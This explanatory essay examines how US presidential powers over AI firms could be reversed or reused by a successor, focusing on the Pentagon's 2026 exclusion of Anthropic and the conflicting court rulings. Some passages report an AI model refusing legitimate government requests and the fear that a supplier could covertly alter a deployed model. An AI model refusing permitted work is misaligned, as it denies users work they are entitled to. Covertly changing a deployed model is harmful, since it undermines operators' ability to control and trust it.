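# Partisan capture of AI regulation: what happens to government power over AI firms when the presidency changes hands

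## How a president gains power over AI firms, and how that power can be undone

A US president can help or harm an artificial intelligence company in several ways without a new law from Congress, and nearly all of these powers pass to the next president on inauguration day. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, a "supply chain risk". The label bars a supplier's products from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, and according to Quartz no American company had received it before. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not agree to contract terms that allowed fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. While the label was still only a threat, the political scientist Henry Farrell asked in *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, on the blog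 Programmable Mutter, how a Democratic administration in 2029 might treat firms on better terms with President Trump if it "could just dictate terms". His examples were Palantir, whose software is deeply embedded in federal agencies, and Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Whether a successor can undo what this administration did to a firm is a separate question from whether a successor can turn the same power on other firms. Reversal means undoing the action, whether a later administration, a court or Congress does it. Reuse means that a later administration keeps a power its predecessor used and applies it to different targets or opposite ends.

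A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order and still keep the authority behind it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a rule about workplace notices. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not oblige them to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal required only the president's signature, but none removed the authority to tell contractors what notices to post. The younger Bush used that authority to bring back a notice about union dues, and Obama used it to require a notice about the right to organise.

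The label on Anthropic works the same way. A later defence secretary could withdraw it with a letter, but the statutes behind it would remain, and so would any court ruling that reads them broadly. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications firms, objects that the September 2026 appeals ruling in the case does this. Withdrawing the label also would not bring back lost business. Usama Fayyad, an AI specialist quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, plausibly predicted that many corporate customers would hold back from Anthropic while the dispute lasted.

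Partisan capture is the use of regulatory or purchasing power to reward or punish firms for their political alignment, so that officeholders can make firms serve their interests. The term resembles regulatory capture, an older idea that the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. Both can happen at once, as when a company's owners help a candidate win and then shape the rules their rivals must obey.

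Elections are also supposed to change policy. A president who campaigned against reporting rules for AI developers and then repeals them for every developer has kept a promise, even if some of his donors profit. A measure looks like partisan capture when it depends more on firms' political allegiances than on their conduct, but the evidence is rarely conclusive. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes federal money going to projects with Republican support, most recently a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. A party that favours gas will fund gas pipelines, so the pattern fits ordinary policy about as well as political reward.

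### The levers

The six powers that matter most for AI firms all belong to the president or to officials he can dismiss, rather than to an independent agency.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It binds agencies, so it usually affects a company through what those agencies buy, fund, license or investigate. Its authority must come from the Constitution or a statute, and it cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated.

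As a customer, the government can write conditions into its contracts, buy elsewhere, or exclude a supplier outright. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an agency head can bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from its contractors' subcontracts. The agency head must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Nada Sanders, a professor of supply chain management at Northeastern University, expected the Anthropic episode to make contract terms "less negotiable" for every technology company that sells to federal agencies.

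The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, direct supplies and demand information from industry. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it before labelling the company a supply chain risk instead. According to the law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Act would in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have already turned the law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Earlier that month, the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) had remarked in *Would You Believe That,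 by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that a "truly socialist president" would do well to read the statute carefully, and had pointed to its support for renewable energy.

Under US export controls, chip companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 the administration was requiring the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD to hand over 15 per cent of their Chinese chip sales in return for licences, according to Fortune (2025). Commerce revised its licensing policy for chips bound for China on 13 January 2026, according to a letter to Trump from Senator Warren's office (2026). The share for Nvidia's H200 chip is now 25 per cent, according to WTOP's *Donald Trump Stocks* (2026). Officials can grant, price or withhold a licence for one firm at a time, which leaves far more room for favouritism than a published rule that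 treats all sellers alike.

A president can also pressure firms informally. On 7 August 2025, Trump wrote of Lip-Bu Tan, the head of the chipmaker Intel, "The CEO of INTEL is highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately." Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025) reported that he gave no evidence of what the conflicts were. Such a post has no legal force, so a successor has nothing to revoke, but it carries weight because the president has other powers over firms.

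### The government's stake in Intel

The last lever is ownership, and Intel is the leading example. On 22 August 2025, fifteen days after the post about Tan, Intel announced that the government would take 433.3 million of its shares, or 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from money the government had already awarded to Intel. Some $5.7 billion was unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises domestic chipmaking, and $3.2 billion was from an award for making secure chips for the military. Intel reported in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a formal notice to investors, that in exchange it got faster payment of the $5.7 billion and release from most of its obligations under the grant agreement.

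How freely Intel agreed is now at issue in federal court. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) draws on court documents reported by the magazine WIRED, including Intel's notes of a call in which David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned the chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider what the administration's goodwill could be worth, including in its dealings with customers. Intel's lawyers reject the claim of extortion and say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

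The administration has a serious argument for the deal, which is that taxpayers who finance a private company should share in its gains. Those gains have been large but unsteady. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the shares at about $61 billion at their June 2026 peak and about $24 billion in early November. The documents do not suggest that Intel's politics prompted the demand; Trump's public complaint was about Tan's ties to China. But Shapiro's advice about customers brings the case close to partisan capture, because it treated the administration's goodwill as something a company could buy.

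The terms of the Intel stake give the government little formal control. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote as the board recommends, except in certain cases such as a proposal to unwind Intel's relationship with the government. But the government also writes and enforces the rules Intel must follow, and Intel warned investors about having a shareholder with those powers. Farrell, in Programmable Mutter, uses the sociologist Alondra Nelson's phrase "regulation through ownership" for this arrangement, which gives the executive direct influence with little oversight from Congress.

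A later president who disliked the arrangement could sell the government's Intel shares. The agreement barred any sale for a year after closing and now permits only broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks spread the shares across many buyers, so a president could not pass the whole block to a friendly investor. Selling would not restore the original terms, because Intel has given up its claim to the grants and the government has given up its right to reclaim or share profits from the $2.2 billion it had paid earlier. Intel also told investors that a later Congress, court or administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable", and that contracts are hard to enforce against the government.

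Reusing this power looks simpler than undoing it. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026), another Cato publication, counts 40 federal equity deals under Trump and notes a growing number of proposals from Democrats for a permanent body to manage such holdings. Daleep Singh, a former deputy national security adviser to Joe Biden, said in January 2026, "I think we have to institutionalize industrial policy."

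### How executive actions end

The quickest way to undo a president's power over AI firms is to revoke the order or policy it rests on. A president can generally cancel any earlier president's order, and an agency head can usually withdraw a predecessor's contract policy or exclusion. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, once said that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" one of Bush's orders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* says that terms for military AI that officials settle among themselves have "no durability beyond the next change in political winds". Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive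 Orders* notes that Congress cannot directly override an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the president alone.

A regulation takes longer to remove. The agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and give reasons for its final decision. In FCC v. Fox (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing course must acknowledge the change and offer good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove it better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or upsets serious reliance on the old policy. In DHS v. Regents (2020), the Court reviewed the first Trump administration's decision to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The Court agreed that the administration could end the programme, but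 set the decision aside because the Department of Homeland Security had ignored a narrower option and people's reliance on the programme. These requirements slow a repeal, but an agency that repeals a rule with proper reasons can later write another under the same statute.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a faster way to overturn recent regulations. A resolution needs only a simple majority in each chamber and cannot be filibustered in the Senate, but the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. The next Congress can also overturn rules issued in the last months of an outgoing administration, so the Act works best when one party has just won the White House and both chambers. Once a rule is overturned, the agency cannot issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a new law authorises it, so a later administration cannot simply bring the rule back.

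Vacatur is a court order that cancels an agency's action. Whether later administrations can use the same power depends on the court's reason. If the court holds that the statute never gave the agency that power, later administrations lose it too, at least where the ruling binds. If the court finds only that the agency explained its action badly or skipped a required step, the agency can fix the error and try again.

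An administration may also leave a law in place but choose not to enforce it. Courts seldom review such choices, following the Supreme Court's decision in Heckler v. Chaney (1985). This is the least secure kind of relief for a company because the law still applies. For most civil penalties, the government has five years to sue, which is long enough for a new president to begin a case over conduct a predecessor tolerated. Non-enforcement also gives the sitting president leverage over the firm, which has a strong incentive to stay in his favour.

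Some powers expire unless Congress renews them, including most of those in the Defense Production Act, which Congress has renewed repeatedly since 1950. Unlike a revocation, an expiry date forces Congress to vote on the power itself, but legislators who expect their own party to hold the presidency next have little reason to let it lapse.

### The limits that courts apply

Firms that sue over these actions most often argue that an agency acted arbitrarily. Judges reject this argument if the agency considered the relevant facts and explained how they led to its decision, even if the judges would have decided differently. The Supreme Court held in Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992) that this review covers agencies but not the president, so a company generally has to challenge what an agency did to carry out a presidential order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export licensing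 from this review, so a chip company that is refused a license has few legal options.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a firm for what it says. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has extended that protection to government contractors, and in NRA v. Vullo (2024) it held that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech on their behalf. A company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government harmed it, and that the speech was the reason. Most cases are decided on the last point. Four law firms that Trump had singled out in punitive executive orders all won in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*, though the Justice Department has gone back and forth on its appeals. Anthropic failed to show that its speech was the reason in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United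 States Department of War* (2026), where the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Partisan capture is hard to prove for the same reason, since an official with a political motive will often have a commercial or military reason as well.

Due process under the Fifth Amendment concerns procedure, so a company can receive a fair process and still lose its contract. Before the government takes away a protected interest, it must normally tell the company why and give it a fair chance to answer. In urgent cases the hearing can come afterwards, and the 2018 supply chain law expressly allows an agency to delay its notice when national security requires it.

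All of these arguments weaken when the government invokes national security. Judges defer to the executive's predictions about danger because they lack its expertise and access to intelligence, and because a mistake could kill people. The case for deference is strongest in military procurement, where a commander has to know that a system will work when needed. But an official can also cite national security to hide a political motive, and judges do sometimes examine whether the stated reason is the real one. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), a census case, the Supreme Court refused to accept an official reason that it found contrived. It is much less certain how far a court would go in a security case, and a Democratic defence secretary who excluded a company close to Trump would ask for the same deference.

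## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings on it

The Pentagon expanded its business with Anthropic for most of 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon also began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

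Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects a target and fires without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the military AI platform GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

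On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order covered all AI suppliers, so it looks like ordinary policy. The government's actions after Anthropic refused the terms are harder to classify.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

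At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump told every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a shipbuilder with a navy contract from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. The government has since conceded that no statute allowed this ban on contractors.

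The formal justification came after the posts. Michael finished a four-page memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The removal ran slightly late. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 per cent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). By early October the department had told reporters that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

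### The two exclusion laws

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws. Only the Pentagon can use the first, section 3252, which Congress enacted in 2010. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives the Pentagon and other agencies a similar power in section 4713 of the federal procurement code.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
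| The conduct | Sabotaging a system, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise "subverting" it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" it |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures; no advance hearing for the supplier | To the supplier, with a chance to respond before the decision |
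| Urgency exception | None needed for the supplier, who has no statutory right to advance notice | The agency head may delay notice for an urgent national security interest, but must then give it as soon as practicable |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems and technology for them | An agency's information technology contracts, and subcontracts for its work |
| Court of review | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

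Congress passed section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. In 2012 the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Agencies have rarely used the FASCSA power, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed after a hearing in the Anthropic case. An earlier order under that 2018 Act targeted Acronis, a Swiss software firm.

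The Pentagon did not need either law to stop buying Claude. It could have let the contract lapse or chosen a competitor, and Anthropic had offered to help. But Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products, and the government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would be inadequate for dealing with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael had never mentioned this concern in his memo and that the ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies.

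### The case for excluding Anthropic

The government mainly argues that public officials, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and voters can replace the officials who apply those limits. A supplier that adds its own prohibitions gains, in Hegseth's words, "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The argument applies whether or not Anthropic's two restrictions are wise, because another supplier might object to nuclear deterrence or to helping a particular ally, and the Pentagon would face the same difficulty.

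Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and he filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Retired senior officers, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

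Such uncertainty is most dangerous in wartime, and the war with Iran began the day after Trump's post. An officer cannot wait during an operation for lawyers to decide whether a task counts as autonomous warfare. Michael said in a written declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but the Pentagon took the offer as a request for a role in its chain of command.

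The government could also point to an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a real operation while talking to a company that supplied the military with operational software. The D.C. Circuit majority treated this as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use, and said that it left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic responds that Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company did not object to that use. Lin also noted that the government never established whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. The episode suggests that the two sides read their contract differently, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would obstruct an operation.

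The government's technical argument changed during the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the point. It then argued that a future version could arrive with hidden changes reflecting the company's "moral and policy judgments". This concern is more serious, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The legal site Lawfare summarised the government's fear as undisclosed guardrails that express a company's private morality and could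 endanger troops and civilians.

Any AI supplier could hide changes in a new model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models. The difference, it argued, was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. This argument has some logic, since a supplier that has announced moral objections to certain missions has a motive for tampering that other suppliers may lack. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they install it, and the government offered no evidence that this testing would fail. Constantin reported that a memo Trump issued in June also bars suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying, without the government's approval, a model that troops depend on. Such a rule seems less intrusive than exclusion, although it is of little use against a supplier that the Pentagon expects to cheat.

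An early Lawfare analysis acknowledged that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" for the government, but found that the designation went beyond the statute and that the required findings did not hold up. The government had good reasons to want a different supplier, but it needed much stronger grounds to call Anthropic a saboteur.

### The California judgment

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) reported her conclusions that the government had probably violated due process and that the designation was probably unlawful. The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency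 stay.

On 27 August, in the Northern District of California, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, although she ruled for some of the agencies it had sued. She held first that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On motive, she relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Michael had written that the risk grew when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

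The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk, and that it had acted only after the company refused its terms. Lin was not persuaded, writing that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years and that no official had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to give up the restrictions until autumn 2025.

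The breadth of the response is stronger evidence of retaliation. A wish to keep unreliable software out of weapons does not explain why the Office of Personnel Management had to stop using Claude or defence contractors could not buy it for civilian work. Lin also pointed to contradictions in the government's conduct. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security only days before declaring the company a threat to it. After the exclusion, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with uses in cyber defence. The government replied that continued negotiations showed it was not punishing speech. Lin thought officials had more likely wanted to punish the company in public and then make a quiet deal.

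Lin's findings fall slightly short of partisan capture. She found that the government had made an example of a critic, but did not find that it acted because Anthropic favoured the other party. Trump's words were openly partisan, while Michael's memo was about contract terms and publicity. At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

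Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the exclusion. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, and had shown no emergency that could justify delaying the hearing. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier for Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". That ruling required the Pentagon to share its unclassified evidence and hear Hesai's answer before listing it. A hearing might well have mattered in Anthropic's case, because Michael's memo rested on the mistaken belief that the company could still control Claude after delivery.

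Third, Lin held that the Pentagon had misused section 3252. The law covers covert attacks by an adversary, she wrote, and a supplier does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Because the memo also came after Hegseth had announced the result, Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

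Anthropic's losses are harder to measure than the judgment suggests. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were afraid or unsure about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the restrictions took full effect, it would lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other defence-related customers, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. But the March injunction stopped most of the restrictions before anyone could test these forecasts. The government noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown during the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction.

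According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*, the accompanying relief order vacated the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's directive. It also permanently barred the agencies remaining in the case from enforcing those measures. The order did not require any agency to buy from Anthropic, and it left the Pentagon free to use another supplier.

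Anthropic lost entirely on only one claim, that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not proved this. Her judgment therefore forbids a president from using such an order to punish speech, but leaves open how far a president may go in directing agencies' purchases for other reasons. Later administrations could make use of that opening.

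### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in the Washington court from the beginning. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. In early June the Pentagon ruled on Anthropic's request for reconsideration but kept the exclusion in place. Anthropic filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

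The three judges were already divided at a hearing on 19 May. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Henderson dissented.

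The main legal question was whether a supplier could be a "supply chain risk" without any hostile intent. FASCSA covers the risk that a person may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Anthropic argued that the list describes the work of spies and saboteurs, so "manipulate" must also mean something underhand. As CCIA explains, the majority gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to allow something. The majority therefore considered what Anthropic does to Claude, whatever its motives.

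The wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list usually covers only things similar to those already listed.

Once the majority had chosen the neutral meaning, the government could easily prove the facts. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the D.C. Circuit found that these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. The overseas operation gave the Pentagon further reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. He also held that courts owe the Pentagon greater deference when a decision depends on a national security assessment.

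The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. That refusal would have caused the Pentagon the same practical problem even if Anthropic had never explained it publicly. This is the government's best answer to the First Amendment claim, and it applies more easily to a military exclusion than to Trump's government-wide order.

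On due process, the majority accepted that the Pentagon could notify Anthropic after excluding it, because Hegseth had acted on urgent national security grounds. The Pentagon had then promptly told the company of the exclusion and its reasons, and had given it a fair opportunity to contest them.

Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. According to CCIA, she used the same rules of interpretation and the law's legislative history to conclude that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulation".

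Her warning is difficult to answer because almost every commercial AI model refuses some requests, so the majority's definition could cover most of the industry. An agency head would still have to make the required findings, but the court would review them with the same deference it showed here. The judges did not divide simply by the party of the president who appointed them. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

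### How both rulings can stand

Each court reviewed a different order under a different law. Congress gave FASCSA cases to the D.C. Circuit alone, so Lin could not lift the FASCSA exclusion. The D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on contractors. Neither court has to follow the other. An appeal against Lin's judgment goes to the Ninth Circuit and, according to Lee and colleagues, does not by itself suspend her injunction.

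When the courts first split in the spring, AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* observed that the difference between the two statutes partly explained the split, and it still does. Anthropic could fail to qualify as an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system under one statute and still be a "person" that "manipulates" a product under the other. The measures also differed in scope. Lin had to judge a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott, and a contract dispute cannot easily explain either one.

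But the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Lin held that he would not have acted as he did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that he acted because of the contract term. The two rulings are also hard to reconcile on due process, since Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own decision about Hesai. FASCSA's urgency exception may distinguish the two cases, although Lin considered the same weeks in early 2026 and found no emergency.

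In practice, Anthropic cannot sell Claude to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's contractors cannot use the company as a subcontractor on their work for the department. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon. The boundary is not always clear to the companies involved. Over the summer, contracting offices asked contractors to certify their compliance, but the wording varied between offices, so Lee and colleagues advised companies to check each contract separately.

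The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's for the powers of later administrations. A district judge's reading of section 3252 does not bind other courts, but every supplier that an agency excludes under section 4713 must bring its challenge to the D.C. Circuit, where the majority's reading is now the law. A future defence secretary who could use either statute would have good reason to choose section 4713, whether the target was another AI developer or one of this administration's allies.

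### What a new defence secretary could undo

Anthropic petitioned for rehearing en banc on 13 October, asking all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. According to Constantin, the company argues that the majority let the Pentagon exclude it without any prior process and overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation. Courts of appeals seldom grant such petitions, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, found three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and he thinks a rehearing likely. Three cases in eight years show the court is willing to do this but are too few for a confident prediction. The petition was still pending in late November.

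The effect of any reversal would depend on its grounds. If the full court adopted Henderson's definition, no later administration could use FASCSA against a supplier merely for openly enforcing its terms. If the court ruled only that Anthropic should have had notice first, a defence secretary could give notice, wait for the company's reply and exclude it again. A ruling based on Hegseth's motive would protect Anthropic, but an official who did not voice his opinions could still use the power.

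A new defence secretary could withdraw the FASCSA determination without waiting for the courts. He or she could also, with a signature, cancel the 5 March instructions to remove Claude and revoke the January order on "any lawful use". A new president could likewise withdraw Trump's directive and the June memo on modifying military models. Lin's injunction already prevents the agencies she named from carrying out the directive.

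None of those signatures would put Claude back into use. The Pentagon has moved its classified work to other suppliers, whose staff and software have replaced Anthropic's. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was due to end in mid-2027, about 18 months before the next inauguration, so the company would need a new contract and its current models would have to pass the Pentagon's tests. Revoking the January order also would not change the contracts that other companies had already signed under it. The Pentagon would have to renegotiate each one, and a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" to win the business might see little reason to ask for new terms.

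## SpaceX, Palantir and the argument that a successor would use the same powers

Farrell's argument that a Democratic president could turn these powers on Trump's allies begins with the government's dependence on private suppliers. He draws on the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who has studied how companies overtook the state in gathering and using data. Agencies such as the Census Bureau once held more and better information than any firm, but companies now have far more of it and the best tools for analysing it. The government has also contracted out so much of its work that it struggles to perform some basic functions alone. It can move some of this work between suppliers. Farrell notes in Programmable Mutter that the Trump administration has shifted data work from older contractors such as Booz Allen and Accenture towards Palantir. But some suppliers have built their systems so deeply into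 an agency that it can hardly remove them.

Such suppliers are a problem for a president who wants tight control over the executive branch, because they can refuse him. Farrell thinks this explains much of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which ran increasingly essential systems and visibly disliked Trump's politics. By threatening to ruin the company, the administration showed every other essential supplier what might happen if it refused. Alondra Nelson calls this way of governing "hyper-regulation", with a "systematic preference for executive discretion over deliberative process". Companies that do well under it need to stay in favour with whoever holds office.

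Farrell builds on an argument by Nikhil Kalyanpur, a political scientist who describes the alliance between American billionaires and Trump as a "Faustian bargain". Billionaires could oppose Joe Biden without fearing for their companies, but under a president who rewards and punishes at will, they have to keep his favour, and a quarrel or an election can end it. Farrell expects any administration after Trump's to want to untangle the government from self-dealing and private influence, and he thinks broad powers over suppliers would make parts of this easier. He asks what the Defense Production Act might offer "President AOC", meaning the left-wing Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. He presents this as a danger and says he does not want the Act used against Anthropic.

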